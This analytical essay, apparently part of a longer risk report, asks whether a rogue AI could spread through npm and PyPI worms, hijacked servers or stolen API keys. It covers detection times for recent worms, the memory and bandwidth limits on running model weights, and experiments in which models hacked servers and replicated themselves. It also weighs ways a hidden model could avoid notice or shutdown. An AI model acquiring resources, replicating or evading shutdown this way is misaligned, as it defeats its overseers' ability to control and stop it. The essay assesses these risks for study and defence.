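The first version of the Shai-Hulud worm appeared in September 2025. Researchers detected a second version on November 21, and it compromised more than 25,000 GitHub repositories within 72 hours, according to Docker's *Security that moves fast* (2025). At its peak it added about 1,000 every half hour. These figures count repositories, not machines, and may include some that the worm used to post stolen credentials.

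A group called TeamPCP later wrote a similar worm, Mini Shai-Hulud. The security training organisation SANS warns that no data links the group to whoever made the 2025 original. A new wave of this worm began with TanStack's packages on May 11, 2026. By the end of the day, Unit 42 had counted 373 malicious versions of 169 npm packages, plus some packages on PyPI. JFrog's *shai hulud here we go again* reports that every malicious package was flagged within 24 hours of publication. JFrog sells a filter that holds back new releases, so the report also promotes its product, but the short delay fits the other cases.

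The worm that hit keyv in August 2026 spread further, infecting more than 440 npm packages in under four hours and over 860 in the end, according to CyberScoop's *Massive supply-chain attack compromises 440 packages under four hours*. Together those packages had over 2 billion installs a month, or about 11 million every four hours on average. Far fewer installs must have been malicious, since many projects keep to older versions and the worm did not infect every package at once. Several security companies were tracking the worm as it spread, and Wiz saw no new infected packages after the first four hours.

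In September 2026 another worm, sckit, appeared on npm and PyPI at the same time. It was in two packages from MemTensor, whose software gives AI agents long-term memory. *首波AI代理記憶體供應鏈攻擊現蹤 npm與PyPI平台遭蠕蟲入侵* (林, 2026) dates the malicious versions to between 02:23 and 05:55 UTC on September 23. Zanki's report for Socket, *MemTensor npm and PyPI Packages Compromised in Credential-Stealing Supply Chain Attack* (2026), came out at 09:16, so discovery took less than seven hours.

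sckit ran when someone used the packages, and blocking install scripts would not have stopped it. It also contained code for publishing itself on both registries with stolen credentials. But Antipov (2026), in *Один червь одновременно захватил npm и PyPI*, reports that researchers found no further infected packages, and that both registries were offering clean versions again by September 28. The ability to spread evidently doesn't guarantee that a worm will.

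The table compares these worms with the uploads that come closest to combining wide reach and long exposure:

| Case | Recorded reach | Time before discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Shai-Hulud 2.0 (November 2025) | over 25,000 GitHub repositories | noticed near the start |
| Mini Shai-Hulud (May 2026) | 169 npm packages and some on PyPI in a day | under 24 hours |
| August 2026 worm | over 860 npm packages | noticed while it was spreading |
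| sckit (September 2026) | 2 packages | under 7 hours |
| indexed-btree (npm, 2026) | millions of downloads | about 3 months |
| stealer of Amazon keys (PyPI) | 37,100 downloads | about 3 years and 8 months |
| Flare's 64 images (Docker Hub) | 6.5 million pulls | over 4 years |

None of the long-lived cases clearly shows wide reach. The package that stole Amazon keys averaged about 28 downloads a day, many of them perhaps by mirrors. Flare's images have a large download total, but a small number of servers could have produced it. The most likely exception is indexed-btree, which lasted three months and had millions of downloads, but nobody has published how many machines were behind them.

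A campaign outside the registries comes closer to wide, low-visibility placement. PolinRider, which researchers link to North Korea, has planted malware in more than 7,600 GitHub repositories and may have been active since February 2025 (The Hacker News, *North Korea-Linked PolinRider Poisons Over 7,600 GitHub Repositories to Spread Malware*, 2026). The operators got into many of them with GitHub access stolen from developers. Individual repositories may have been infected for less than the campaign's possible 21 months, and the number of infected machines is unknown. Still, the campaign's apparent length suggests that many small footholds can outlast one large one, since no single removal ends the campaign.

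The comparison so far concerns how long an upload goes undiscovered, but placement depends on how long the malicious code keeps running on the machines it infects. A worm caught in four hours could still leave programs running for months on servers whose owners never read the warnings. The biggest gap in the case against this kind of placement is that nobody seems to have measured how many machines remain infected after a large registry attack.

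### A miner's megabytes and a model's weights

An AI model consists mostly of weights, the numbers it learned in training. Their size on disk is the number of weights (also called parameters) multiplied by the bits used for each. Storing each weight in 4 bits is a common way to shrink a model, though it reduces quality somewhat. At that precision, a model with 30 billion parameters takes 15 GB and one with a trillion takes 500 GB.

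Over a connection of 100 megabits per second, a 5 MB miner downloads in under half a second, a 15 GB AI model in 20 minutes and a 500 GB model in about 11 hours. Many build machines would be shut down before even the smaller model finished downloading.

A server without a graphics processor can run a model if it has enough memory, but it may do so slowly. Models write text one token at a time, each token being a word or part of a word. For every token, the processor has to read the active weights from memory, which gives a simple upper limit:

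tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ size of the weights read per token

A dense model reads all its weights for every token, while a sparse model reads only the parts it needs. A sparse model can therefore be much faster, but the whole model still has to be in memory. The estimates below assume a server that can read 100 GB of memory per second. Large modern servers can be several times faster, and small cloud machines are often slower.

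| Model at 4 bits | Memory for weights | Read per token | Maximum speed | Time to write 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 billion parameters, dense | 15 GB | 15 GB | 6.7 tokens/s | 4.2 hours |
| 35 billion, sparse (3 billion active) | 17.5 GB | 1.5 GB | 67 tokens/s | 25 minutes |
| 122 billion, sparse (10 billion active) | 61 GB | 5 GB | 20 tokens/s | 1.4 hours |
| 1 trillion, dense | 500 GB | 500 GB | 0.2 tokens/s | 5.8 days |
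| 1 trillion, sparse (30 billion active) | 500 GB | 15 GB | 6.7 tokens/s | 4.2 hours |

Real speeds would be lower because an agent also has to read files, web pages and command output, and ordinary processors handle long texts slowly. The server's normal work would also compete for the same memory.

Even without a graphics processor, an ordinary server with 32 GB of memory could run a medium-sized sparse model at a useful speed. But models of this size are far less capable than the best ones, at least for now, and a trillion-parameter model needs more memory than nearly any hijacked machine would have.

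Splitting a large model over many machines solves the memory problem, but losing any one machine can then stop the whole model. Suppose that 32 machines each hold about 16 GB of a trillion-parameter model, and that each has a 1% chance of disappearing each hour. The chance that all 32 last an hour is 72%, and the chance that they all last a day is about 1 in 2,000. Spare copies of each part would help but would require even more machines.

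The machines would also have to pass intermediate results to one another for every token. With 32 steps and a delay of 50 milliseconds per step, one token would take 1.6 seconds. A miner only needs to exchange short messages with its pool.

A hidden model would probably be easier to notice than a miner. It would need a very large download and many gigabytes of memory, and it would slow other programs while it was working. It could avoid some of this by staying idle, but then it would get little done.

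### Stolen or rented computing power

In 2024, METR introduced the idea of rogue replication, in which AI agents acquire resources and evade shutdown. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey that draws on that work, lists what such an agent would have to do: earn money, obtain new computing power, install and maintain copies of itself, and adapt to countermeasures. The emphasis on money suggests that the agent would pay for at least some of its computers. Two experiments from 2026 instead test an agent that steals access to them.

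In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could break into a deliberately vulnerable server with suitable graphics processors, copy a set of weights to it and get the copy running. Qwen3.6-27B, an open model that runs on one A100 graphics processor, succeeded in 33% of the runs in which it didn't refuse. The larger Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, which had to copy about 119 GB, succeeded in 19%.

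Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of its runs, but it copied the larger Qwen model's weights because it had no access to its own. A rogue version of a closed model would first have to get its weights out of its developer's systems. In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread from one machine to three others, on three continents, in 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help.

The targets were much easier than most real servers. Each had a simple flaw, no defences and login details stored where the model could find them, and the model did not have to work out which server to attack. Air and colleagues think finding reachable, vulnerable servers with graphics processors would be the main difficulty in practice. They also list signs defenders could look for, including large file transfers and unusual use of graphics processors, but note that both are routine at companies that work with AI.

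Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, tested a worm that doesn't need a graphics processor on every machine. They released it in an isolated network of 33 simulated machines, 28 of which had no graphics processor. Copies on those 28 sent their queries to a model on a machine that had one. Over seven days, the worm spread to an average of 20.4 machines. If a hijacked package reached a few graphics processors and many ordinary servers, the same arrangement could in principle use both.

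This result has some large limitations. Every machine had at least one flaw that the worm could exploit, and none had active security software. In the main experiment, the model ran on a shared set of graphics processors outside the simulated network. Guan and colleagues separately tested whether the worm could set up its own model on a newly captured graphics processor, and it succeeded in 68.8% of 32 attempts. The worm also spread by breaking into machines on a local network, so the experiment doesn't show how well this would work on scattered machines that had installed the same package.

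Renting processors avoids the search for vulnerable servers. Air and colleagues put the price at $1–2 an hour for an A100 and $5–8 an hour for the two H100s used by the larger Qwen model. A rogue AI could try to pay for this by mining on hijacked machines, but it would earn little. A two-core machine earned about $5 a year at the 2022 rate, while renting one A100 all year costs roughly $8,800 to $17,500. Paying for one A100 would therefore take between 1,750 and 3,500 machines mining constantly.

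The largest mining campaigns earned enough to rent a useful amount of computing power. Unit 42 estimated that the 30 Docker Hub images it identified earned $200,000, which would rent one A100 for 11 to 23 years, or about a dozen for a year or two. That could keep a modest number of copies of a mid-sized model running. But renting requires an account and leaves a payment record, and the provider can switch the machine off.

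AI companies' own computers are a third possible source. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* discusses METR's work on whether a model could secretly run copies of itself inside the company that made it. Such a model would already have access to suitable hardware, and perhaps to its own weights, so it would have less reason to use a public registry.

Outside experts interviewed about Air and colleagues' replication experiment for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were more worried about criminals using AI agents to automate known attacks than about an AI acting by itself. The difference may not matter much to registries at first, since malicious uploads from either source could look the same.

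### A small program that calls a model elsewhere

A rogue AI could leave its weights on one server and spread only a small program that would query the model and carry out its instructions. The program could be smaller than a miner and would run on almost any computer. It would use little processor time, so the owner would be less likely to notice it.

Hosting the model elsewhere removes the hardware problem on the hijacked machines but makes them all depend on the host. If the host is an AI company, it can read the requests, limit them or close the account. If the AI runs its own model on a rented or stolen server, no AI company sees the requests, but investigators can follow the traffic to that server and have it shut down. Guan and colleagues chose a model that their worm could run itself, partly so that no outside provider could cut it off.

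A theft from METR in March 2026 illustrates such a dependence. METR (2026) reports that attackers stole one of its API keys, a kind of password that lets a program use a company's AI models, and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. METR was slow to notice because it often runs very large tests, had received the credits for free and could not set a spending limit on the key. Once its staff understood what was happening, they cancelled the key, which ended the attackers' access.

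In those three weeks the thieves used computing services worth three times Unit 42's estimate for all 30 mining images. A stolen key can therefore be far more useful to a rogue AI than a stolen processor. Registry malware already collects such keys. The August worm took AI-related configuration files, and sckit looked for Hugging Face logins, among many other credentials.

A supply chain attack might help a rogue AI more by giving it access to models through stolen API keys than by giving it places to run one. But that access is easier to lose. The owner of a hijacked server has to find and remove the program on that machine, while a provider can disable every copy that uses a stolen key by canceling the key.
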